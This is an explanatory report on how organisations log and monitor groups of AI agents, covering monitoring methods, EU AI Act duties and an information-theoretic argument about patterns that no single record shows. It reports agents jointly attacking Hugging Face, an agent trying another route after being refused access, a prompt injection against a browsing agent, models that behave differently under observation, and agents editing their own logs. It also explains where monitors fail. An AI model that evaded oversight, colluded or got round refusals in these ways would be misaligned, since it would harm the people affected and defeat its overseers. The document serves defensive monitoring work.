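# Detecting Collective Behaviour in Deployments of Many AI Agents: What to Log and How to Monitor It

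## Agents, logs and collective behaviour: the basic ideas

Organisations now run many AI agents side by side, and those agents can affect one another. Detecting collective behaviour means using the records the agents leave to work out whether they are doing something as a group that no single agent is doing alone. The terms for these records come from software engineers, who needed them to follow one request through many connected programs, and the idea of emergence comes from the study of complex systems. Because this vocabulary was not developed for AI agents, some of it fits them awkwardly.

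### Agents and how they affect each other

An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. The model reads its instructions, picks a tool (such as a web search or a computer command), receives the result and picks again until it stops. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses nearly the same definition in its engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources uses a broader one in its summary of *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), which counts any AI system that can perceive its digital environment and act in it with some autonomy. That definition also covers pricing and trading programs that contain no language model.

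An agent run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to stop. Several runs may use the same model at the same time, each with its own instructions and partial view of events, so monitoring has to track each run separately.

A multi-agent deployment is a set of agent runs that can affect one another, whether or not anyone intended this. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A more ordinary example is a shop with one agent that answers customers and another that orders stock. If both use the same inventory database, each can change what the other does, even if the shop's owner thinks of them as two separate products.

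Runs affect each other in three ways. One agent can send another a message. It can delegate, which means handing over a task and waiting for the result. It can also change a shared resource, which is anything that several agents can read or write, such as a file store, a queue, a database or a market. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, makes similar distinctions. Its everyday examples of influence through the environment are traffic lights that order the flow of cars and the tracks an animal leaves, without meaning to inform anyone, that set a predator on a chase.

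Influence through a shared resource is harder to trace in the records than influence through a message or a delegated task. A message normally appears in the records of both sender and recipient, and a delegated task appears in the records of both agents. With a shared file, one run's record contains a write and another's contains a read, perhaps hours later, and neither record may identify the other run.

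### Logs, metrics, spans and traces

Suppose someone asks a planner agent to compare laptop prices at two suppliers. The planner assigns the first supplier to worker A and the second to worker B. Both workers keep notes in one shared file, and the planner writes the comparison.

A log is a timestamped message from some part of the system, for example "10:02:08 search started". OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, which explains the terms behind a common toolkit for recording what software does, warns that logs alone usually lack context, such as where a call came from. A metric is a number that summarises activity over a period: searches per minute, or the share of tool calls that fail. A span is one timed step, with a name, a start, an end and some descriptive details. A trace is the linked record of one request through the system, and it consists of spans. For the laptop request the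 trace might look like this:

| Span | Parent span | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request | none | 0–42 |
| Planner divides the task | Whole request | 0–5 |
| Worker A: first supplier | Whole request | 5–30 |
| Search by worker A | Worker A | 8–11 |
| Worker A writes to the shared notes | Worker A | 28–29 |
| Worker B: second supplier | Whole request | 5–38 |
| Worker B reads the shared notes | Worker B | 31–32 |
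| Planner writes the comparison | Whole request | 38–42 |

The parent column turns eight timed events into a trace. To fill in that column, the software must pass an identifier along at every handover. AWS's *Observability and monitoring for agentic systems*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lists failing to do this as a common mistake, which leaves the team with disconnected fragments it cannot reassemble.

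Even a complete trace can leave out a connection between two agents' steps. Worker B read the notes two seconds after worker A finished writing them, and may have copied a wrong price. No parent link joins the two steps, because parent links show how the task was divided. An engineer would have to infer the connection from the times and the file name. If the workers had served two different customers, their steps would be in two different traces.

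A transcript is the full record of one agent run: prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results. The laptop request leaves three transcripts and one trace. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trace" as another word for transcript. This usage is common, but it blurs the difference between following an agent and following a request. The same post distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, since an agent may finish with the words "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database contains no reservation.

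### Monitoring and observability

Monitoring means checking for problems that somebody has foreseen. DORA's *Monitoring and observability*, from a research programme on how software teams work, describes it as collecting metrics or logs that the team chose beforehand. In the laptop example, an engineer might set an alert for any run that makes more than fifty searches.

In software, observability is the ability to answer questions for which nobody wrote an alert. For example, no standard alert covers whether worker B changed its answer after reading worker A's notes, but an engineer can check this if the system kept the content and time of each read and write.

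The engineer Rudolf Kálmán coined the term "observability" in 1960 for control systems, where it measures how well one can infer a system's internal state from its outputs. *What Is Observability?*, a chapter from the technical publisher O'Reilly, applies the idea to software, where engineers should be able to explain any state the system gets into, however strange, without first adding new code. The chapter's writers disclose that they sell observability tools, so they have a commercial interest in calling traditional monitoring "catastrophically ineffective". Their criticism still has some merit when agents work in groups. If each of ten agents can be planning, searching, waiting or writing, the group has 4 to the power of 10 possible joint states, or about a million, which is too many to write an alert for each.

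DORA advises teams to set alerts on symptoms that users would notice, instead of trying to list every possible cause. This also works for groups of agents if the symptom appears early enough and inside the organisation's own systems, but a slow drift in prices across a market may meet neither condition.

System-level observability is how well someone can work out the state of the whole set of interacting agents from the records kept. Microsoft's *Observability*, a chapter in its guide to multi-agent systems, extends logs, metrics and traces to cover messages between agents, patterns of coordination and cascading errors. Observability need not involve reading everything. Anthropic reports that it tracks the decision patterns and interaction structures of its research agents without monitoring the contents of individual conversations, and that this helped it discover unexpected behaviours.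 However, Anthropic is describing its own product and gives no figures.

### When collective behaviour is emergent

Collective behaviour is a pattern across several agent runs taken together, such as coordination, convergence on one choice or a cascade of errors. Much of it is desirable. "Emergent" is a narrower term, and its definitions differ slightly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, applies it to behaviour of a whole that none of the interacting parts exhibits when viewed individually, and excludes "mere accumulations". Darius and colleagues apply it only to behaviour that one cannot deduce or explain from the single components.

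The "cannot deduce" condition is hard to check because it depends on who is doing the deducing. Three tests are more practical for detection: the behaviour belongs to the group, nobody specified it, and no single agent's record shows it. The third test depends on what records an organisation keeps, since a pattern that is invisible in a bare list of tool calls may be plain in a transcript that includes the agent's reasoning. There is also a formal account of how a pattern can exist in several records jointly but in none of them separately.

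Four cases show where the tests give a clear answer. The price case has two rows because the answer depends on how the agents reach the price.

| Case | Belongs to the group | Nobody specified it | No single record shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error passes down a chain | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Many agents buy the same item at once | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Agents agree a price in messages | Yes | Yes | No |
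| Agents settle on a price without messages | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| A team follows an order to cooperate | Yes | No | No |

Take the chain of errors. If worker A misreads a price and the planner repeats it, the original mistake sits in worker A's transcript, and a careful reader who checks the supplier's page will find it. Smaller losses are harder to catch. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles again and again in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how well the model could answer ten factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly four and a half points each time. A reviewer might let any one of those rewrites through. (GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism and does not measure how fast current models lose facts.)

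Whether such a decline is emergent depends on the definition. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts cascading failures among the "emergent dynamics" of multi-agent systems. On the stricter view, they look like an accumulation, because the eight small losses add up to the whole decline. A chain also lacks feedback. Darius and colleagues adopt Fromm's typology, which puts one-way effects in its simplest class. Its classes of most concern include only systems in which the behaviour of the whole affects the parts in turn.

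The buying case also depends on feedback. In this example, 500 shopping agents, each with a different owner, have the same instruction to buy a certain graphics card if it drops below a set price. The price drops, all 500 order, and the shop runs out. Each transcript contains one sensible purchase. If the agents only reacted to the same signal, the surge is a sum of separate decisions and was predictable from the instruction and the number of agents. Hammond and colleagues discuss this kind of risk as correlated failure, which they expect to grow because many agents will run on a few similar models. But if early purchases push up the price and the rise prompts other agents to buy before it climbs further, the agents are responding to one another through the market, and the case passes all three tests. The two situations need different remedies, because staggering the orders might be enough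 for a shared trigger, whereas a feedback loop may start again.

Sellers' agents can "agree" on prices in two ways. In the first, two agents exchange messages and promise not to undercut each other. Nobody told them to, and the agreement takes both of them, but either transcript alone reveals it, so by these tests it is collusion but not emergent. In the second, the agents reach a high price without any messages, because each finds that cutting its price only provokes its rival to cut too. Each transcript then shows a seller watching a competitor and adjusting, so this collusion counts as emergent, although an agent's written reasoning may still reveal the plan. It is also debatable whether an owner who wrote "maximise profit" specified the result, since the instruction permits a high price but does not describe a joint one.

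The team that follows an order to cooperate clearly fails the test. The planner and its workers display collective behaviour, but somebody designed the division of labour, and the planner's transcript shows it. Such a team can still produce something that nobody ordered. In early versions of its research system, Anthropic found that when the lead agent gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Each of the two duplicate searches could look reasonable on its own, so the duplication is visible only when someone compares them.

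### Two claims about what to watch

Some researchers argue that agents monitored one at a time can look acceptable while the group does not. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a Gradient Institute report commissioned by the Australian government, contains the sentence "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Hammond and colleagues likewise argue that a system may work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm globally. A single genuine example would prove the claim as literally stated, but would not show how often such cases arise or how much damage they do.

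Good arguments support the rival claim that thorough monitoring of every agent would catch most of what matters. A group of agents acts only through its members, so a break-in or an improper payment is always some agent's tool call, and that call should be in a transcript. A careful reader could find both the explicit price agreement and the misread laptop price this way. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues themselves knew of no example of agents built on language models showing collective agency, meaning goals or abilities that exist only at the level of the group.

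A reviewer who compares all the transcripts, matches their times and notes which agent read which file is already practising system-level observability. The claim is a real alternative only if "thorough" means judging each record by itself, and a reviewer working that way would have trouble detecting the silent price and the duplicated search. The claim also assumes that someone holds all the records. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* points to failures that arise between the agents of different organisations, which no single organisation's controls can address.

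Both claims can be true, because group failures that leave every individual record looking ordinary may be real but rare. In that case, an organisation with a limited budget would do well to improve its monitoring of single agents first. That order is harder to justify if such failures are common, or rare but very damaging.

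## What model safety monitoring and regulation ask organisations to watch

An organisation that wants to monitor each agent well before it tries to monitor the group has four main methods. It can screen the text that enters and leaves the model, check the model's written reasoning, review each action before the agent carries it out, or examine the whole sequence of actions in a run. Laws and official guidance add further duties, mostly about products and their records. These methods and rules differ in what they treat as one case, which largely determines whether anyone will notice a pattern that spans several agents.

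### What counts as one case

The smallest unit to monitor is a single prompt or reply, and the next is an agent run. An account covers everything one customer does, perhaps over months and many runs. A developer can also study every customer's use of a model, while a regulator usually looks at a product, which may combine several models with ordinary software.

The same activity can look normal at one of these levels and strange at another. Suppose a company sets an alert for any run that makes more than fifty searches, and ten runs each search the same supplier's website forty times. The website receives 400 searches without triggering an alert. Counting by account would reveal the surge if all ten runs belong to one customer, but if they belong to ten different customers, an engineer would have to count by website. The same log entries can be used for all of these counts, provided that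 each entry names the run, the account and the website.

Many companies seem to do little account-level monitoring. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected experts' views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. Workshop participants told them that many organisations do not check for breaches of their terms of service.

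### Classifiers on prompts and replies

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as acceptable and forbidden. Its developer defines what is forbidden, gathers examples of both kinds and trains the classifier on them. The classifier then scores each new piece of text, and if the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the text or alerts a person. An input classifier checks the prompt before the model receives it, and an output classifier checks the reply, sometimes while the model is still writing it.

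For an agent, the input includes everything its tools return. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a 2025 case of "prompt injection", in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent will read. A hidden instruction in a web page directed Comet, Perplexity's browsing agent, to the user's banking site to extract login details. A classifier might have detected this instruction, but only if it checked the web page as well as the user's request.

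A classifier's recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. Because harmful cases are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work. If ten of 100,000 messages a day are harmful, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate flags nine harmful messages and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is genuine. At five minutes per alert, a day's alerts would take about 84 hours to review. Raising the threshold for flagging a message reduces the number of alerts but causes the classifier to miss more harmful messages.

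Security teams already struggle with too many alerts. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout, and analysts who face thousands of alerts a day routinely miss critical ones.

The extra computing is easier to reduce. Anthropic's classifiers originally added 23% to the computing needed to run its model, and Srikumar and Nguyen report that the company has cut this to about 1%. It runs a light check on all traffic and the full analysis only on the small share that looks risky. If the light check alone adds 0.5%, the full analysis can cover only about 2% of traffic before the total exceeds 1%.

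Saving computation this way may let more harmful messages through, because the heavier classifier never receives anything that the light check clears. If each stage has a recall of 95% and their misses are independent, the two together catch about 90% of harmful messages. Srikumar and Nguyen give no recall for either of Anthropic's stages, so readers can't tell whether the two-stage arrangement catches fewer.

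Classifiers are poorly suited to detecting collective behaviour, since every message may be harmless on its own. A classifier that scores one message at a time would have missed the duplicated searches in Anthropic's early research system.

### Chain-of-thought monitors

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a second model. It receives the reasoning the agent wrote before acting and a description of what counts as misbehaviour, and returns a score or a short verdict. The software then applies a threshold, much as it would with a classifier.

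The method can give early warning, because an agent may write down a plan to get round a restriction several steps before it acts. It can also help with ambiguous actions such as deleting a file, where the command looks the same whether the agent is tidying up or trying to hide something. Srikumar and Nguyen note that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* calls for this kind of monitoring so that someone can spot unsafe plans before the agent acts on them.

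All this assumes that the written reasoning reliably shows what the agent will do. Rao and colleagues quote several researchers who doubt that it always does. Yampolskiy argues that a system could change its behaviour when it is aware of monitoring and so mislead observers about its intentions. Balesni and colleagues describe models that appear cooperative under observation but pursue other goals when they are unlikely to be detected. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about the method, but they think developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" to preserve it, by deploying slightly weaker models or spending more on each answer.

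An agent's reasoning can also provide information about groups. The agent may write that it expects help from another agent, or name the source of a figure it took from one. But a monitor that receives only worker B's reasoning can report that worker B relied on worker A's price, not whether the price was wrong. To check the price, the monitor needs something to compare it with, such as worker A's transcript or the supplier's page.

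### Review of tool calls before execution

An agent can do damage quickly. Srikumar and Nguyen recount that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. Reviewing tool calls before they run is meant to prevent such damage. When the agent proposes a call, the software holds it while a monitor examines the call and some of its context. The call runs only if the monitor approves it.

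The Indian Express describes a basic monitoring setup from METR, a research organisation that works on AI safety. One AI system reviews each action that another proposes, and if it rates the action as potentially harmful, it pauses the evaluation and passes the action to a person. METR identified four ways this can fail: a harmful action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, escape detection, or reach a human reviewer who wrongly clears it.

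If the arrangement handles 95% of harmful actions correctly at each of the four points, and the failures are independent, it stops only about 81% of them. Human misjudgement is a realistic cause of such failures. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert in June 2026 about agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue.

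Review also slows agents down, so organisations tend to reserve it for risky actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of Dayos, a company that automates office work. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

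An agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of its reasoning records every two weeks. For another 30%, such as diagnosing failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

This is a sensible way to allocate attention, but it rates requests by type and not by their combined effect. A hundred password resets in an hour would all fall into the lowest tier, even though together they might suggest that someone was taking over accounts. The reviewer might notice at the next audit, up to two weeks later.

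### Monitors of action sequences

Some misbehaviour is visible only in the order of an agent's actions. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that one of its agents had accessed the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to summarise public data on medical spending, and when the site refused it access by one route, it tried another. A reviewer who saw only the second request might well have approved it. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that the monitoring system should have treated trying another route after a refusal as a red flag.

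A sequence monitor compares a run's actions and their results, in order, with the task. It can apply a fixed rule, such as an alert when an agent is refused and then tries another route. It can also pass the record to a model and ask what the agent appears to be doing. Monitoring the sequence also helps detect gradual changes, such as an agent gaining access to one more system each day until it has far more power than anyone approved.

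The method needs much more computation on long runs. A monitor that rereads the whole record after every step must process about 500,000 steps over a run of 1,000. Checking every fifty steps reduces that to 10,500, but a harmful action may then go unnoticed for up to fifty steps. Google DeepMind, which published a plan in June 2026 for monitoring its internal agents, expects that containing and overseeing them will need "increasingly costly measures" (quoted by Srikumar and Nguyen).

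Arora names four behaviours that current monitoring is especially likely to miss: slow and persistent attempts, coordination visible only across the group, agents editing their own activity logs, and agents using a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. A sequence monitor should help with the slow attempts and perhaps with the misused tool. It cannot be trusted to find edits in a log if that log is its only evidence, and following one run more closely does not show what the other runs were doing. Arora also argues that a monitor can only be as good as the boundary it checks behaviour against. An organisation that has never specified what its agents may do together has no boundary for checking the group's behaviour.

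An engineer can give a sequence monitor the actions of several runs at once, but common ways of saving money can make this harder. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend heavier monitoring of high-stakes deployments and point to network security, where engineers may log one packet in every thousand. If a company kept one agent run in a thousand at random, it would keep both sides of a given exchange between two agents only about once in a million. Sampling whole groups of connected runs would work better.

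### The EU AI Act: logs and the people who keep them

Companies choose whether to use the four methods, but the EU AI Act is law. Its most detailed monitoring duties concern "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and supply it under their own name, from deployers, who use it.

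*Article 12*, as set out on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to identify situations in which a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring once the system is in use, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The list does not mention other agents, parent tasks or shared files.

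Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. The period should suit the system's purpose, so it can be longer. But if prices drifted upwards over a year, a company could lawfully have deleted the records of how the drift began.

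Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If they have reason to think the system may present a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. If the provider's instructions do not mention other agents, a deployer can follow them faithfully without ever comparing two agents' logs.

The scope of the logging duties also depends on where one system ends and another begins. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy, without limiting how many agents it may contain. A bank that buys a planner agent and ten worker agents as one high-risk product should get logs that cover the whole product. If it buys the planner from one firm and the workers from another, the natural reading is that these are two systems, and that the logging and retention duties apply to each separately.

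### Interaction with other AI systems

The Act comes closest to requiring system-level observation in Article 72, on what providers must do after a product reaches the market. They must collect and analyse data on the performance of their high-risk systems throughout the systems' lifetime. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, this monitoring must include, "where relevant", "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds "other devices and software" to that phrase. (A recital explains a law's purpose but does not create duties.)

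This arguably implies that someone must be able to join the records. Article 12 requires logs that help with monitoring under Article 72, and Article 72 can require an analysis of interaction, so a log that makes this analysis impossible would fall short of its purpose.

The argument has limits. The article does not define "where relevant", and it allows monitoring to be proportionate to the risk and the technology. A provider might therefore satisfy it with a written assessment of likely interactions and no shared identifiers. The sentence also concerns interaction between one AI system and another, so it does not directly cover agents inside the same product. The article places the duty on the provider, who may see very little. For example, it gives the maker of a pricing agent no general right to the logs of a competitor's agent.

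The Commission must adopt guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, and this may add more detail. If the template included a field for other systems and the identifiers that link their logs, that would do much to settle the question.

### Serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which the Act defines as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" lead to one of several listed kinds of harm, as quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). Once a provider establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, it must report immediately to the authority in the country concerned. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death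 and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects some of the evidence, but the record of a group failure may be elsewhere, such as in a queue or file store that belongs to someone else.

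A harm with many small causes would be difficult to report. Suppose credit agents at several banks, bought from different providers, all begin to refuse the same kind of applicant. Each refusal looks routine, but a person whom every bank rejects may lose access to credit. The word "indirectly" seems broad enough to include a system that was one cause among several, but each provider would know only about its own refusals and might never learn that there was anything to report.

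### When the duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them. Law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses. Law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Both dates also appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the logging rule, *Article 12*.

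It is less clear when the duty to report serious incidents begins. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026, which would be well before the duty to keep the logs an investigator would need. But Orrick describes the postponement as applying to obligations for high-risk systems generally. On that reading, Article 73 has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

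### Models used only inside a company

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025 as the start date for these rules. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. This duty applies at the level of the model. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover these reports, but the law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies subject to both articles to align their procedures where possible.

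It is doubtful whether Article 55 applies to a model that a company uses only internally, such as the unreleased research model that OpenAI has said was the primary driver of the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web, a news outlet, argues that the duties apply once a company places a model on the market. It cites no court or regulator for this reading, but the wording of the Act gives it some support. In the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), Article 2 covers providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market.

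The company might have a duty in two other ways. An internal agent might count as an AI system that the company has put into service, but the high-risk duties would apply only if the agent's use fell into a high-risk category, and research or coding probably would not. The company might also have to report if a released model took part in the same incident. That result would be odd for a group of agents, because the duty to report an incident that arose from the group as a whole could depend on which model one member used.

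Providers of general-purpose models can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties. The code lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies that can be a source of systemic risk. However, a provider can look for these tendencies by testing one model, and the list does not oblige it to link the records of running agents.

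### Guidance from the United States and Singapore

The NIST report creates no duties. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers to describe the difficulties of monitoring AI after deployment. They considered only an AI system and its "immediate interacting components". They sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. No category covers groups of agents, perhaps partly because few organisations were running large groups of agents when the workshops took place in April and May 2025 and the literature search ended that June.

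Group problems still appear throughout the report under other headings. Participants described logs scattered across different parts of a system. The report quotes Biswas, who observes that communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant, so a reviewer can only approximate what the whole group was doing. Agent identifiers are not yet standard, and Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and activity details could help an outsider identify an agent's user. Paeth and colleagues note that a harm spread across thousands of people may be unobservable in any one of them, which is close to the problem of the credit agents.

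Singapore's framework deals with groups more directly. Its current edition, published in May 2026 and updated in June, added a section on systemic and multi-agent risks. IMDA warns of miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and of emergent behaviours that nobody can predict by testing each agent individually. In one example, a customer-service agent offers refunds to settle complaints while a second agent, whose job is to protect revenue, blocks them. IMDA notes that researchers are still studying how far groups of agents bring different kinds of risk.

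IMDA's advice on records is also broader. It treats logging as one of the core components of an agent, recording actions, decisions and interactions across all the other components. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it advises organisations to log every action and make it attributable. It also recommends taint tracing, a security method in which engineers map all the workflows in a system and follow how untrusted data could move through them. Engineers could use this map to see which agents could influence one another and to decide which records they will need to join.

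All of this is advice. The government's announcement of the first edition, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as guidance for organisations.

### What the rules forbid and what they leave out

None of the provisions above forbids an organisation from joining its own agents' logs. An organisation may add an identifier to every handover, record each read and write of a shared file, and keep all its logs for longer than six months, as long as it respects data protection law. When organisations do none of this, it is usually because no rule clearly requires it.

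Legal obstacles can prevent organisations from sharing logs with each other. Pratt and Tanjaya, quoted by Rao and colleagues, note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy commitments to business customers may also block sharing. Two firms whose agents trade with each other could therefore be unable to combine their logs, even if both keep excellent records.

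The table compares the methods and rules by what they observe and whether they require records that someone can join across agents.

| Method or rule | Unit of observation | Purpose | Trigger | Retention | Joinable records required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Prompt or reply | Block forbidden content | Score above a threshold | Company's choice | No |
| Chain-of-thought monitors | Reasoning in one run | Find harmful plans | Score above a threshold | Company's choice | No |
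| Tool-call review | One proposed action | Stop harm in advance | A call that needs approval | Company's choice | No |
| Action-sequence monitors | One run | Find patterns over time | Rule or score | Company's choice | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk system | Trace risks and support monitoring | Automatic during use | At least six months | Not expressly |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | High-risk system and, where relevant, its interaction with others | Check continued compliance | Continuous | No period in the article | Not expressly, but arguably implied where interaction is relevant |
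| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Incident linked to a high-risk system | Inform authorities and investigate | Serious incident | No period in the article | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (incident reports) | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Inform the AI Office | Serious incident | No period in the article | No |
| NIST report by Rao and colleagues | One system and its immediate components | Describe challenges | None | None | No, it sets no duties |
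| Singapore framework from IMDA | One agent or a system of agents | Guide organisations | None in law | None in law | No, but it advises logging interactions |

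## Theory: what separate records cannot show

Most of the methods and rules described so far judge one agent, or one product, at a time. A mathematical argument shows that such monitoring can miss a pattern completely, even if the monitor never makes a mistake:

1. A monitor that judges each agent's record by itself can use only what that record contains.
2. Two groups of agents can leave individual records that look exactly alike, even though the agents in one group act independently and those in the other follow a joint rule.
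3. Some of these joint rules do harm.
4. The monitor must therefore give both groups the same verdict, and for one of them the verdict will be wrong.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. A small example proves that identical-looking records can hide a joint rule, but we need evidence from experiments and incidents to learn how often such rules arise among real agents.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) makes the stronger claim that even perfect "local alignment", where every agent behaves as its developers intend, cannot prevent emergent failure when feedback, network structure and collective incentives "dominate behavior". This claim is about what causes failures, whereas the four steps are about detecting them. A group of well-behaved agents might fail and still leave obvious evidence in one agent's log. The claim is also close to true by definition, because it covers only cases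 where collective forces outweigh what the individual agents do.

### Three agents and a hidden rule

Suppose three agents bid for delivery contracts. In each auction an agent either bids (1) or stays out (0). Agents A and B each decide as if by tossing a fair coin. Agent C bids only when exactly one of the other two does. Engineers call this rule exclusive-or, and the example is also known as the parity example because the number of bids is always even. Four outcomes are possible, all equally likely:

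| Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Bids in the auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each agent's column has two 0s and two 1s, so each agent looks like a fair coin. Any two columns contain each possible pair of values once, so every pair of agents looks like two unrelated coins. But three unrelated coins would produce eight outcomes, and four of those never occur here.

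Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and eight have 3 bits. Total correlation is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy:

H(A) + H(B) + H(C) − H(A, B, C) = 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit

*Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2019) describes total correlation as the strength of the "collective constraints" on a system, which are the limits on the group beyond those on each member. If the agents were independent, total correlation would be zero.

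Mutual information is the same calculation for two variables, and it measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For agents A and C it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so A's bids are useless for predicting C's. If we treat A and B as one variable with an entropy of 2 bits, its mutual information with C is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit, which is all of the uncertainty about C. Knowing C's bid also makes A's and B's bids informative about each other. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) gives the mutual information between the two inputs as 0 bits, rising to 1 bit when the output is known.

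Checking every pair of agents would therefore miss the rule, and checking larger subsets can fail in the same way. Suppose nine agents each toss a coin to decide whether to bid, and a tenth always makes the total number of bids even. Any nine of the ten then look independent. The total correlation is still 1 bit (10 − 9), but detecting it requires all ten records.

Someone who compares the right records can find the rule quickly, because three independent agents would produce an even number of bids in ten consecutive auctions only about once in a thousand attempts. The difficulty is choosing which records to compare. A hundred agents form 161,700 groups of three, so some groups will fit the rule by chance.

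Agent C has to find out what A and B are doing. If it does so by reading their messages, its transcript will contain them, and its written reasoning may even state the rule. The example then works only against a monitor that receives just a list of bids. But if a scheduling program works out all three decisions and sends each agent a plain instruction to bid or stay out, each full transcript shows an agent following an ordinary instruction, and none contains the rule.

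### Redundancy and synergy

Total correlation measures how strongly a group's members depend on one another, but not the kind of dependence. If all three agents copy the same coin toss, their separate entropies still add up to 3 bits, but their joint entropy is only 1 bit. The total correlation is therefore 2 bits, twice that of the parity example, although copying is much easier to detect because comparing any two agents' records is enough.

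Copying is a case of redundancy, in which several variables carry the same information. The parity example is a case of synergy, in which the information is available only from the variables in combination. To tell which dominates, Rosas and colleagues propose a measure called O-information. It equals the total correlation minus the "binding entropy", the part of the joint entropy that two or more variables share. It is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does.

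| Behaviour of the three agents | Mutual information of any pair | Total correlation | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coin tosses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All copy one coin toss | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Parity rule | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Each makes two decisions, one copied and one under the parity rule | 1 | 3 | 0 |

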